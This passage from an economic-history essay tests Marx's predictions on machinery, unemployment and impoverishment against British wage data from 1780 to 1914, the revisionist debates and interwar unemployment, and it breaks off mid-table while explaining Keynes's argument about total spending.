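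Marx also wrote that his general law, like all others, is "modified in its working by many circumstances", and declined to analyse them there. He made this remark about the growth of the reserve and of pauperism, a few paragraphs before the sentence about high or low payment, and it makes the law a tendency that other forces can offset. A defender can fairly use it to explain a decade in which the reserve shrank. But Marx did not name the circumstances or say how strong they could be, so the remark would not be enough to defend the prediction if the reserve failed to grow over a century.

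On balance, Marx asserted relative impoverishment throughout. In 1847 and 1865, and in some passages from 1849, he also predicted an absolute fall in real wages. In *Capital*, however, he limited absolute impoverishment to the reserve army and paupers, and claimed that working life would get worse for other workers.

### The predictions

Marx's argument contains eight predictions, and some could fail while others hold.

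1. **Displacement without automatic compensation.** Machines put people out of work, and nothing ensures that the savings re-employ those same people. It would be wrong if displaced workers regularly found comparable jobs soon afterwards because of the spending and investment that the machines made possible.
2. **Labour demand falling relative to capital.** Each additional £100 of capital employs fewer people than the last. Total employment can still rise, so a growing number of jobs does not refute this.
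3. **The persistent reserve claim.** Some people who want work, or more work, remain without it even at the top of a boom, and each slump adds to their number. Lasting full employment under private ownership would contradict this.
4. **The growing reserve claim.** The reserve becomes larger relative to the employed workforce from one boom to the next. A reserve that stayed at 5 per cent for a century would support the persistent claim and contradict this one.
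5. **Relative impoverishment.** Workers receive a falling share of what they produce. Marx asserted this consistently, and a stable or rising labour share over several decades would count against it.
6. **Absolute impoverishment.** For workers in general, this means falling real wages, which Marx predicted in 1865 but did not make part of his general law in *Capital*. For the reserve and the paupers, he predicted spreading misery in *Capital* too. His further claim that work itself gets worse needs evidence on hours, safety, security and control over the job.
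7. **Centralisation of capital.** Fewer and larger firms control a growing share of production. The number of shareholders can increase at the same time, since Marx counted joint-stock companies as a means of centralisation.
8. **Revolt and expropriation.** Workers whom large-scale industry has brought together organise, rebel and take the means of production from the few remaining owners. Marx expected this to result from capitalist development itself, so the relevant evidence is what happens in the most industrialised countries.

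## Wages and employment in Britain, 1780 to 1914

Marx took most of his evidence from Britain, so British records are a fair test of his predictions. The records are fullest for cotton, the first industry to mechanise on a large scale. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that cotton grew from about 1 per cent of national income in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13.

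### The hand spinners

Before the factories, women spun most of Britain's yarn at home, fitting the work around farm labour and childcare. The historian Benjamin Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people did this work in 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. Spinning was probably the largest occupation outside farming. It paid little, but almost anyone could do it. In *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry*, the cotton manufacturer recalled that cottagers aged seven to eighty could earn one to three shillings a week and so avoid asking the parish for relief.

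In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton by hand. Samuel Crompton's mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and by 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300. Radcliffe remembered that by 1788 nearly all the hand-wheels had gone into storage. Machines for wool and flax came later.

Nobody collected unemployment figures, so Schneider used written descriptions of local work. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found plenty of employment for women, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on the poor laws received replies from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent (some of them the same parishes) reported seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none. Among the places that appear in both surveys, more than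 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time and none reported it in the 1830s, when half had only little or irregular work for women.

Other changes had reduced village work too. Threshing machines, for example, took winter earnings from farm labourers and provoked the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32. But a number of parishes cited the loss of spinning unprompted. Factory textile jobs employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and men and boys held more than half of them. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed other work. Some of these people certainly found it, so the figure is not an estimate of unemployment.

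The effect on hand spinners depended greatly on where they lived. In Lancashire, protests against spinning machines died down after 1779, because cheap yarn created work for weavers and many former spinners took up the loom. Farming villages had no such trade to enter. A pamphlet of about 1794, *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, describes labourers' wives and daughters who had no other paid work except when they could work in the fields.

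Marx largely missed the case of the hand spinners. In *Capital* he used spinning as an example of machines that had not displaced anyone. Matching the mules of his day, he wrote, would take 100 million people with spinning wheels, and those millions had never existed. He was right about that, but several hundred thousand hand spinners had existed. They fit his account of the reserve army well, because most of them became underemployed rather than wholly unemployed.

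### The hand-loom weavers

The same cheap yarn made hand-loom weaving one of the best-paid manual trades in the country for a time. The figures below are for cotton. The pay figures come from the statistician G. H. Wood, and the numbers of weavers come from Wood and later historians.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | – | 6s. 3d. |
| 1780 | 37,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s. 0d. |
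| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s. 3d. |
| 1830 | about 240,000 | 6s. 3d. |
| 1850 | 43,000 | – |

A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food weavers' earnings could buy. A week's income bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds in 1818–25. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand-loom weaver.

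Hand weavers' pay had fallen by more than half by 1820, when there were only 14,150 power looms. A power loom worked at about the speed of a good hand weaver but ran for longer, so these looms could replace perhaps 23,000 full-time weavers, a tenth of the trade. The number of hand weavers was still rising. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the high pay had attracted too many people. Marx described this "flow of people" into the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in pay to the power loom, and think it helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery. But the power loom explains the early fall much less well than it explains why pay never recovered and why the trade almost disappeared after 1830.

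Marx wrote that in 1838 the hand-loom weavers "with their families" still numbered 800,000. Elsewhere in the same chapter he left out the families and wrote that the power loom had thrown 800,000 weavers on the streets. Historians count about 240,000 cotton weavers at the peak. The first figure is plausible if there were a little over three people to each weaver. But the number of weavers fell by about 200,000 between 1830 and 1850, so the second figure is more than three times the number of jobs lost.

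By 1861 the textile factories employed 230,654 power-loom weavers, nearly as many as the hand trade had at its height. A national total does not show that these jobs went largely to women and young people. A man who was thirty in 1820 was seventy-one by 1861. Few hand weavers moved to the factories early on, because some valued their independence too much and power weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820.

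Hand-loom weavers' high earnings may also have hastened the arrival of the power loom, which later ruined them. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculated how fast a power loom had to run to earn its owner a 15 per cent return. At the cloth prices of 1800–14, when weavers were expensive, it had to throw the shuttle about 38 times a minute, allowing for stoppages. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 reached 35 and came into commercial use. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 throws a minute, a speed that took roughly another two decades to reach.

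Ireland provides a second test. Power looms could weave linen by the 1840s, but Ulster manufacturers kept their hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. They bought power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had reduced the labour supply and wages had risen. This strongly supports Marx's claim that employers adopt machines when labour is expensive, but the claim may not hold for every invention. Allen argues that expensive labour also led to the mechanisation of spinning, but Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found that hand spinners were not highly paid before the machines arrived.

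### Marx's cotton table and its sequel

Marx thought factory workers were just as exposed to new machines as hand workers. He cited official returns for British and Irish cotton factories as evidence.

| | 1857 | 1861 | 1868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 2,210 | 2,887 | 2,549 |
| Power looms | 298,847 | 399,992 | 379,329 |
| Spindles | 28,010,217 | 30,387,467 | 32,000,014 |
| Workers | 379,213 | 451,569 | 401,064 |

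Between 1861 and 1868 the cotton industry added 1.6 million spindles and lost 50,505 workers, or 11 per cent. Spindles per worker rose from 67 to 80. Marx concluded that the cotton shortage during the American Civil War had caused misery that should have been temporary, and that machinery had made it permanent.

Marx's dates favour his conclusion because the industry was near the top of a boom in 1861 and in a slump in 1868. His own table shows nearly 22,000 more workers in 1868 than in 1857. The fall in the number of factories is better evidence for centralisation, although many of the small mills that closed were speculative ventures only a few years old.

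Later returns contradict the word "permanent". Cotton factories employed 482,903 people in 1878 and 523,030 in 1904, according to figures that Winston Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, gave Parliament (Hansard, 1909). The 1878 figure was already 31,000 higher than in 1861. The census counted differently, so its figures are not directly comparable, but they also show growth. The number of cotton workers in England and Wales rose from 529,131 in 1901 to 605,177 in 1911, according to A Vision of Britain's *1911 Census of England and Wales*.

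Employment in cotton grew because sales grew faster than output per worker. Many of those sales were abroad, and some displaced hand weavers in India, as Marx pointed out. British employment figures don't include those weavers. Cotton also became a smaller part of the British economy. Its factories employed 16 per cent more people in 1904 than in 1861, while the population of England and Wales grew by more than half. Most of the additional workers therefore had to find jobs elsewhere, and wages and unemployment across the whole country show whether they did so on good terms.

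### Allen's "Engels' pause"

National output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. These figures are from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen named the first period after Engels, who described Manchester at the end of it.

On Allen's figures, workers' share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Workers' share then recovered to about 60 per cent around 1900, but slipped again before the First World War.

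Allen's explanation is that inventions made equipment and buildings scarce. For example, if a village has 100 workers and 100 looms, and an improvement lets each worker run two looms, the owners need only 50 workers. They can easily replace anyone who asks for more pay, so they keep the gain. If they save part of it and build more looms, they will eventually have 200, enough to employ all the workers again. The owners then have to compete for workers, and wages rise.

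Allen's model applies this reasoning to the whole economy. It has three main parts:

1. Output depends on capital, land and effective labour, meaning the number of workers multiplied by how productive technology makes each of them. Capital and labour are poor substitutes, so extra productivity is of little use without extra capital.
2. Workers save nothing. Capitalists save about 20 per cent of their profits, and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents.
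3. Savings pay for new capital, so a shift of income towards profits speeds up investment.

When invention accelerated after 1800, effective labour grew faster than capital. The return on capital rose and wages stagnated. Higher profits then paid for more investment, which rose from about 6 per cent of national output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century capital had caught up with effective labour, and from then on wages grew with productivity.

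Allen also ran the model with parts of the history removed. Without faster invention, output per worker did not grow and inequality did not increase. Without population growth, wages kept up with output, because owners did not have to equip and house so many more workers. But population growth alone was not enough to hold wages down, since Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

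Allen's model matches the timing of the pause in wage growth, which he did not build into it. He did set it to match the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, so its fit at those two dates is not evidence for it. The model also leaves out unemployment, because Allen used the historical size of the workforce and ignored changes in the proportion of people at work. It can therefore explain why pay stood still but not how many people were unemployed.

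If Allen is right, Marx correctly described the period in which he formed his ideas, when technical change shifted income from workers to owners. But Marx expected accumulation to keep workers down, while in Allen's model it eventually raises their pay.

### Crafts's objection

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the fall in labour's share. He first corrects the 46 per cent rise in output per worker to 39 per cent, using Allen's own method. Newer estimates of national output give almost the same result. He then measures pay in two ways, with the same money wages in both. For 1780 to 1840 his tables give these increases:

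| | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | 38% |
| Pay, adjusted for the prices of what workers bought | 21% |
| Pay, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced | 44% |

The second line shows how far workers' living standards rose. The third shows what workers cost employers in terms of goods produced, so it is the one to compare with output per worker when calculating labour's share.

Suppose a weaver lives on bread, which stays at a shilling a loaf, while better machines raise the cloth woven per worker by half and the price of cloth falls by a third. Each worker's cloth then sells for the same total as before and buys no more bread.

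| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth per worker in a week | 10 yards | 15 yards |
| Price of a yard | 12d. | 8d. |
| Value of the cloth | 10s. | 10s. |
| Weekly wage | 6s. | 6s. |
| Wage in loaves | 6 | 6 |
| Wage in yards of cloth | 6 | 9 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% |

Pay measured in bread has not risen, although output per worker is up by half. Labour's share is still 60 per cent, and the employer has gained nothing, because the gain has gone to buyers of cloth through lower prices. Comparing output per worker with pay measured in bread would wrongly suggest that labour's share had fallen to 40 per cent.

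In Britain's case, many of those buyers were foreign. A given quantity of British exports bought 44 per cent less foreign produce in 1840 than in 1801, largely because manufactures such as cotton cloth had become so cheap. British workers spent much of their pay on food, which had not become cheaper to the same extent.

Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 61 per cent in 1770, 56 per cent in 1800, 59 per cent in 1840 and 60 per cent in 1860. Profits rose from 17 to 31 per cent between 1770 and 1860, but this gain came from landowners, whose rents fell from 22 per cent to less than 9. Workers' income therefore kept pace with that of property owners as a whole but fell behind that of capitalists. Marx's image of a cottage beside a palace fits workers' position relative to capitalists, but these figures do not support his claim that workers receive a falling share of what they produce.

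Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share in money terms, which requires no price index. Using older estimates of national income, he found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. The dispute is therefore also about how large Britain's money income was. Crafts uses newer estimates, and Allen's later study of incomes by social class also supports him, giving labour 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence now favours Crafts, although his series jumps from 59 to 65 per cent between 1840 and 1850 and falls back to 60 by 1860, so small movements in it mean little.

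The two men agree that a generation worked through the first industrial revolution with almost no rise in real pay. In Crafts's table, average pay bought less than 5 per cent more in 1830 than in 1790. Britain had still avoided the fall in wages that such rapid population growth would once have caused. Two other estimates put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 higher, at 35 and 46.5 per cent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them. None of these estimates shows a general fall in real wages over the period.

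Average pay also leaves out much of what Marx meant by a worsening life. Some historians think people worked more days a year, which would mean they gave more labour for the same goods. Death rates in the growing textile towns rose from the 1820s, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Averages of men's earnings also exclude the women who had lost their spinning work.

### Unemployment, poor relief and emigration

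Figures that bear directly on the reserve army begin in the 1850s. The Board of Trade later estimated unemployment from the records of some trade unions that paid benefit to members who were out of work. The approximate figures below compare booms with booms and slumps with slumps.

| Boom year | Union members out of work | Later slump year | Union members out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2% | 1868 | 8% |
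| 1872 | 1% | 1879 | 11% |
| 1882 | 2% | 1886 | 10% |
| 1890 | 2% | 1893 | 8% |
| 1899 | 2% | 1908 | 8% |
| 1913 | 2% | – | – |

Unemployment returned in every slump and never disappeared in a boom, which is consistent with the persistent reserve claim. But some of the 1 or 2 per cent unemployed in good years were between jobs, so the boom figures support that claim only weakly. They are much stronger evidence against the growing reserve claim. After half a century of mechanisation, the rate at the top of the boom in 1913 was about the same as in 1860, and the slumps had not got worse.

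These figures cover only a small minority of workers, mainly skilled men in trades such as engineering and shipbuilding. They leave out dockers hired by the day, women sewing at home, and most labourers, who belonged to what Marx called the stagnant part of the reserve. When Charles Booth surveyed London in the late 1880s, he judged that about 30 per cent of its people lived in poverty, many because their work was irregular or badly paid. So there was a large reserve outside the unions, but a single survey cannot show whether it was growing.

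Poor relief figures cover people whom the unions did not. On an average day, about one person in twenty in England and Wales received relief around 1850, and about one in forty by 1900. These figures exaggerate the decline in poverty, because in the 1870s the authorities began refusing help to many people unless they entered a workhouse, so fewer applied. Even so, they do not support Marx's prediction that pauperism would grow with wealth.

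Emigration might have kept all these numbers low. Marx argued that machinery made workers redundant and so encouraged them to leave for the colonies. In 1913 nearly 400,000 British and Irish people sailed for countries outside Europe, when the workforce was about 20 million. Some were children and many later came back, but the outflow was large enough to affect the demand for jobs at home.

Departures did not usually peak in slumps, as they should have if most emigrants had been unemployed. About twice as many people left in 1883, when few union members were out of work, as in the depression of 1879, and departures were also high in 1913, another boom year. Emigrants went when there was work in America or the colonies, and many gave up a job to go. They therefore look more like the farm labourers in Marx's latent reserve than like the unemployed.

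Emigration probably hid part of this latent reserve. If everyone had stayed, employers would have had more people to choose from and wages would have risen more slowly. But this does not mean that every emigrant would have been unemployed. They would have spent their wages in Britain, and some of the British savings that financed railways in Canada and Argentina might have gone into houses and factories at home.

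### Why wages rose

On Allen's figures, real wages rose by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900, and output per worker by about 1 per cent. Productivity growth could therefore account for most of the increase in wages. These figures do not explain why workers benefited from higher productivity when they had not done so before, or where the other 0.6 percentage points came from.

Allen answers the first with capital accumulation. His model reproduces the general rise in wages up to 1913, a period he did not use to set it up, although it fits labour's share less closely after 1860. If Crafts is right, there is less to explain, because labour's share never fell much and living standards improved once productivity grew faster and workers' food stopped getting more expensive relative to the goods they made. Steam power, for example, added almost nothing to productivity growth before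 1830 and had its greatest effect between 1850 and 1870.

Cheap food is a plausible explanation for the other 0.6 per cent. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain, in 1846, and from the 1870s railways and steamships brought in American wheat. In the example of the weaver, the price of cloth fell while the price of bread stayed the same. These changes made bread cheaper too, so wages could buy more even if employers paid no more. Allen accepts that this helped but denies that it was decisive, since his model produces rising wages without it.

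Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on power. They argue that a machine can raise average output per worker without making an employer more willing to hire another worker, and that even a helpful technology may not raise pay if workers cannot bargain. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. The law punished workers who combined to raise wages, while employers in the same district could quietly agree not to hire anyone who had left another mill. Acemoglu and Johnson say that after about 1850 railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work in design, maintenance, repair and offices, and workers gained votes and stronger unions.

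The first change may have begun earlier than they suggest. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. The second change, the spread of unions and the vote, came too late to have started the rise in wages. Real pay was growing by nearly 0.9 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, but most working men had no vote until 1867 in the towns and 1884 in the countryside. Even in the early 1890s only about one worker in ten belonged to a union. Unions and votes may well have helped workers keep their share later on, particularly in organised trades, but in the national figures their effect cannot be separated from that of a growing demand for labour.

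The law had a clearer effect on who worked and for how long. Cotton factories employed 61,923 child half-timers in 1878 and only 17,651 in 1904. Their total workforce grew by 8 per cent over that period, or by 20 per cent excluding half-timers. Between 1891 and 1901 the number of cotton workers in England and Wales fell by 3.1 per cent, but the number aged 15 and over rose by 1.9 per cent, so children accounted for the whole decline. This fall in employment was an improvement that workers and reformers had demanded from Parliament for decades.

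## Revisionists, the Depression and Keynes, 1890 to 1945

By the 1890s the German Social Democrats were officially Marxist and the largest socialist party in Europe, while wages in the industrial countries had been rising for decades. In the party's 1891 programme, its leading theorist, Karl Kautsky, still wrote of growing misery. *On the Formation of Marxism* (Gronow, 2016) recounts that Engels, commenting on a draft, doubted this and held that organised workers could limit their misery to some extent but could not escape insecurity. This fits the British record, in which pay rose but slumps still put about one union member in ten out of work. Eduard Bernstein, who had worked closely with Engels in London, thought the party had to change much more than the programme's wording.

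### Bernstein and the tax returns

In *Evolutionary Socialism*, first published in German in 1899, Bernstein tested Marx's predictions against income-tax returns. His best figures came from Saxony, Germany's most industrial state.

| Yearly income | People in 1879 | People in 1894 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £40 | 828,686 | 972,257 | 17% |
| £40 to £80 | 165,362 | 357,974 | 116% |
| £80 to £480 | 85,882 | 148,026 | 72% |
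| Over £480 | 4,921 | 11,404 | 132% |

The poorest group shrank from 76 to 65 per cent of the people assessed. In England, the number of families with £150 to £500 a year rose from 300,000 in 1851 to 990,000 in 1881, while the population grew by about 30 per cent. Bernstein concluded that the propertied classes were growing in number and as a share of the population. He also pointed to the rising number of shareholders.

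He thought one could have predicted this without statistics. Modern industry turns out enormous quantities of goods, and a few magnates could not consume them all even with stomachs ten times the normal size. Exports do not solve the problem, because foreigners pay with goods of their own. So either the workers or a large middle class must be consuming the rest. (This leaves out goods that nobody consumes, such as the machines and railways in which owners reinvest their profits.)

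The Saxon figures are good evidence against absolute impoverishment, but they don't show whether workers were falling behind. If everyone's income doubled, people would move into higher bands in the table, but each person's share of total income would stay the same. The richest group grew fastest. A middling income also doesn't make someone an owner, since an engineer on £200 a year may own no means of production.

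Bernstein remained a socialist. He read Marx's chapter on the fall of capitalism as describing a tendency that laws could weaken or even stop, and he cited Marx's own praise for what the Factory Act of 1847 had done for Lancashire textile workers. He thought Marx had carried out an honest inquiry but near the end made it fit a conclusion he had reached before he began. Bernstein cared little about a fixed final goal and wrote that "the movement is everything". He believed workers could advance through elections, trade unions and co-operatives, whether or not the number of capitalists fell.

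### Kautsky and relative impoverishment

Kautsky agreed that a new middle class of salaried and professional people was replacing the old one of craftsmen and shopkeepers, but denied that members of the new class were owners. *Completely different foundations* (Kautsky and Macnair, 2025) reprints in translation his figures from the German censuses of 1882 and 1895. In industry, proprietors fell from 39.6 to 28.7 per cent of the workforce, while salaried staff rose from 2.8 to 4.4 per cent and wage labourers from 57.6 to 66.9 per cent. In the economy as a whole, wage labourers rose only from 66.1 to 67.8 per cent, partly because the self-employed share in farming had increased.

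Kautsky divided misery into physical poverty, which means lacking what the body needs, and social poverty, which means falling behind what society can provide. He accepted that workers were slowly escaping physical poverty, but he thought social poverty was growing because output per worker rose faster than pay.

In *Social Revolution* (1902), Kautsky supported this with British figures from the statistician Arthur Bowley. Total wages rose from £392 million in 1860 to £699 million in 1891 but fell from 47 to 43.5 per cent of national income. Incomes subject to income tax rose from £376 million to £782 million. Kautsky treated these incomes as surplus value and calculated that the rate of exploitation had risen from 96 to 112 per cent.

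The calculation is weak. Income-tax payers included well-paid officials, who lived on salaries. The wage share had also reached its low point of 42 per cent by 1880 and then recovered slightly, and Robert Allen's later estimates show labour's share rising in the second half of the century. Kautsky argued more convincingly that the average pay rise of 40 per cent concealed large differences, since cotton workers gained 75 per cent and woollen workers 13.

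He also had to explain how workers who never read statistics would notice that they were falling behind. He answered that they could see how the rich lived. The third-class railway carriage had hardly changed in fifty years, while first-class passengers now travelled in palace cars. Workers came to want more, and their wages rose too slowly to pay for it.

Kautsky denied that he had revised anything, and he could have cited Marx's 1849 comparison of the small house and the palace. But Gronow calls his position a revision, with good reason. Marx had said in 1865 that wages would tend to sink, and Kautsky gave this up for organised workers in advanced countries. He also made the claim harder to test. A falling labour share is a definite prediction, but Kautsky sometimes described misery as the gap between workers' needs and their means, and he expected their needs to grow as they organised,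 so misery by this definition could increase even if a union doubled its members' pay.

The relative reading therefore preserves something Marx did say, but it weakens the link between misery and revolution. People who are getting poorer under capitalism have an obvious reason to overthrow it, while those whose pay rises more slowly than profits may just ask for a bigger rise. Kautsky replied that workers fight because they do not own the means of production, not because they are hungry, and that better-off workers fight harder. This plausibly explains strikes, but it does not show that the strikers would go on to take over the factories.

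### Luxemburg and the postponed collapse

Rosa Luxemburg thought that Bernstein had abandoned socialism, because workers could never dispossess the capitalists unless capitalism collapsed. He expected credit and cartels to soften crises. In *Reform or Revolution*, she answered that credit lets firms expand beyond what their markets can absorb, then disappears when trade turns down and they need it most. She argued that cartels could not rescue every industry at once, because each raises profits in its own industry at the expense of others. She also disputed Bernstein's evidence that medium-sized firms were surviving. In her view, such firms pioneer new products and methods, but large firms periodically wipe them out, so their number can hold steady even though few last.

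Luxemburg's argument about credit was good, and in a later edition she could cite the crises of 1900 and 1907. Severe crises do not show that capitalism must end, but in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) she tried to prove that it must. Workers can buy only part of what they make, and owners do not consume all the rest, because they want to invest. Owners have to sell the remaining goods before they can invest, and she thought the buyers had to be peasants, craftsmen and colonies outside the capitalist economy. Each conquest opens a market but also draws more of the outside world into capitalism. She concluded that imperialism both prolonged capitalism and hastened its end.

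The obvious objection to Luxemburg's argument is that owners who want to expand buy machines from one another, and the extra workers they hire buy food and clothes, so owners need no outside customers as long as they keep investing. Bukharin (1925), a leading Soviet Marxist, argued in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* that she was wrong at every stage of her analysis. Her prediction is hard to refute, since she gave no date and allowed that catastrophe could come long before the outside markets ran out. A world war began the year after her book appeared, but capitalism survived it in most industrial countries.

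### A permanent reserve army?

Unemployment after the First World War was far worse than anything in the British union records before 1914. Lewis Corey, an American Marxist who believed that capitalism had passed its peak, collected figures for several countries in *The Decline of American Capitalism* (1934). The rows below use different definitions, so the figures are better compared within a row than between rows.

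| | Before the war | 1920s, outside the main slumps | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5% | 12% | 17.6% (1932) |
| Germany, trade unionists | 2.3% (1907–13) | over 11% (1923–27) | 43.8% (1932) |
| United States, industrial workers | 7.9% (1910–13) | 9.0–9.5% (1923–29) | 35.2% (1930–33) |

A further 22.6 per cent of German trade unionists were on short time in 1932. Corey thought that 17.25 million Americans, 35 per cent of everyone with an occupation, were out of work by the spring of 1933. The economist Stanley Lebergott later put the rate for that year at about 25 per cent, which was still the worst in the country's history.

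Corey argued that the reserve army of unemployed workers had become permanent. When markets were growing quickly, industry had taken back the workers that machines displaced. But markets were now growing more slowly than output per worker, so he thought many of the unemployed would never work again. He expected 7 to 9 million Americans to remain jobless even if production returned to its 1929 level.

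Marx's best evidence came from Britain. In 1932 a Royal Commission found that most of the unemployment of 1923–29 had not come from trade depression and had persisted through good years. It estimated that 395,000 to 718,000 of the 3.26 million insured workers in seven industries were surplus. So for two decades Britain fitted even Marx's stronger claim that the reserve of unemployed workers grows from one boom to the next. But machines were only part of the cause. Employment in British export industries fell from 2,485,000 in 1924 to 2,000,000 in 1930, as foreign customers bought elsewhere or stopped buying.

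### Machines or lost sales

Corey's figures also allow a comparison of the two causes, because the number of workers an industry needs equals its output divided by output per worker.

| | Output | Output per worker | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 1899–1909 | +59% | +16% | +37% |
| US manufacturing, 1919–29 | +38% | +40% | –1% |
| US railways, 1919–29 | +2.5% | +12.5% | –9% |
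| Germany, 1929–32 | –40% | +17% | –49% |

Rising productivity in the 1920s let American manufacturers sell far more goods without needing more workers. Corey calculated that manufacturing, mining, farming and the railways had together lost over a million jobs. His unemployment series covers only industrial workers, however, and he acknowledged in a footnote that shops and services were hiring much faster, though he thought not fast enough to absorb everyone.

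In the slump after 1929, falling production reduced Germany's need for labour more than rising productivity did. If output per worker had stayed the same, the fall in production would have cut the labour needed by 40 per cent. If production had held steady, the rise in productivity would have cut it by about 15 per cent. The second figure overstates the effect of new machines, because firms in a slump close their least productive plants and keep their best workers, which raises average output per worker without any new technology.

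The causes of unemployment are easier to distinguish in individual occupations. Sound films put 9,885 American cinema musicians out of work, half of those in the trade, which is as plain a case of technological unemployment as that of the hand-loom weavers. But architects lost work because hardly anyone was building houses, not because machines had replaced them, and one survey in 1933 found unemployment among them as high as 98 per cent.

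A Marxist can reply that the lost sales came from machinery, since displaced workers buy less. But the 1,155,000 workers Corey counted as displaced in the 1920s were too few to explain much of this directly. If none of them had found other work, they would have made up about 7 per cent of his unemployment total for 1933. Corey also didn't blame technology alone. He wrote that displacement becomes permanent only when production grows too slowly or hours stay too long, and he called permanent unemployment a social and economic problem. If he was right, faster growth in demand might cure it.

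### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, published as the slump was beginning, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". American factory output per head had risen by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, and he thought farming might soon change as quickly. He also blamed unemployment partly on the banking system, which he thought was keeping interest rates too high.

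Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold over a century, provided there were no major wars or great population growth. People's basic needs would then be met, although their wish to outdo their neighbours might never be satisfied. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's forecast was more ambitious than it looks. A country starting from a 48-hour week would need output per hour to grow by between 2.6 and 3.3 per cent a year for a hundred years to reach both a fifteen-hour week and living standards four to eight times as high. Keynes did not explain why employers would offer the shorter week. Marx had imagined a similar future of free time in his notebook of 1857–58, but he thought workers would first have to take over the surplus they produced. Keynes expected this future to come gradually,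 with property still in private hands.

### Working hours since 1870

Working hours have fallen a long way, but not nearly that far. Gilmore's *The working week in manufacturing since 1820* reports weeks of 60 to 90 hours in the nineteenth century and about 40 today. The largest falls came with the eight-hour day after the First World War and later with the five-day week. The decline stalled in the 1950s and 1960s.

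Annual hours also reflect holidays and part-time work. DataHub's *Working Hours* shows that annual hours in twelve countries roughly halved after 1870, to between 1,340 and 1,840 in 2000. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the 2023 average at about 1,340 hours per worker in Germany, 1,520 in Britain and 1,800 in the United States. Fifteen hours a week with no holidays is 780 hours a year. Keynes was roughly right about income. Since 1930, income per head has risen four- or fivefold in Britain and six- or sevenfold in the United States, but people have taken most of the gain as goods and services.

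Marx's claim that machinery lengthens the working day holds up well for the period he studied. Gilmore reports estimates, mainly for Britain, that urban workers put in 150 to 200 days a year before the Industrial Revolution and over 300 during it. At eleven hours a day, that is a rise from roughly 1,900 hours a year to 3,300. The claim failed as a forecast for later capitalism, since hours fell for most of the following century while the use of machinery grew.

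A Marxist could still say that employers did not shorten the working day voluntarily. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, found that before 1913 European countries where more men could vote had shorter hours, and that unions had a similar effect after 1950. Belgium passed a series of laws on hours after all its men gained the vote in 1893. In North America, laws mattered less, and shorter hours came mainly from bargains between workers and employers competing for labour. Hours have therefore fallen a great deal under private ownership, though often only after workers pressed for shorter ones.

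The Depression also showed the limits of sharing out work. In 312 New England factories, most of which followed the codes of the government's recovery programme, employment rose by 20.7 per cent between June and October 1933. Total hours worked rose by only 1.3 per cent, so average hours per worker fell by about 16 per cent.

### A different cause and a different remedy

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes explained mass unemployment without reference to machines. Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, notes that in the 1930 essay Keynes had already distinguished unemployment in a slump from technological unemployment. *The General Theory* gave governments a way to deal with slumps.

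Keynes argued that employment depends on total spending. Suppose households spend four-fifths of their income and save the rest, and prices do not change. Owners then grow pessimistic and cut their investment in buildings and machines from £200 million a year to £150 million.

| £ million a year | Before | Owners invest less | Government borrows and spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 200 | 150 | 150 |
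| Public works | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Household spending | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Total income | 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |

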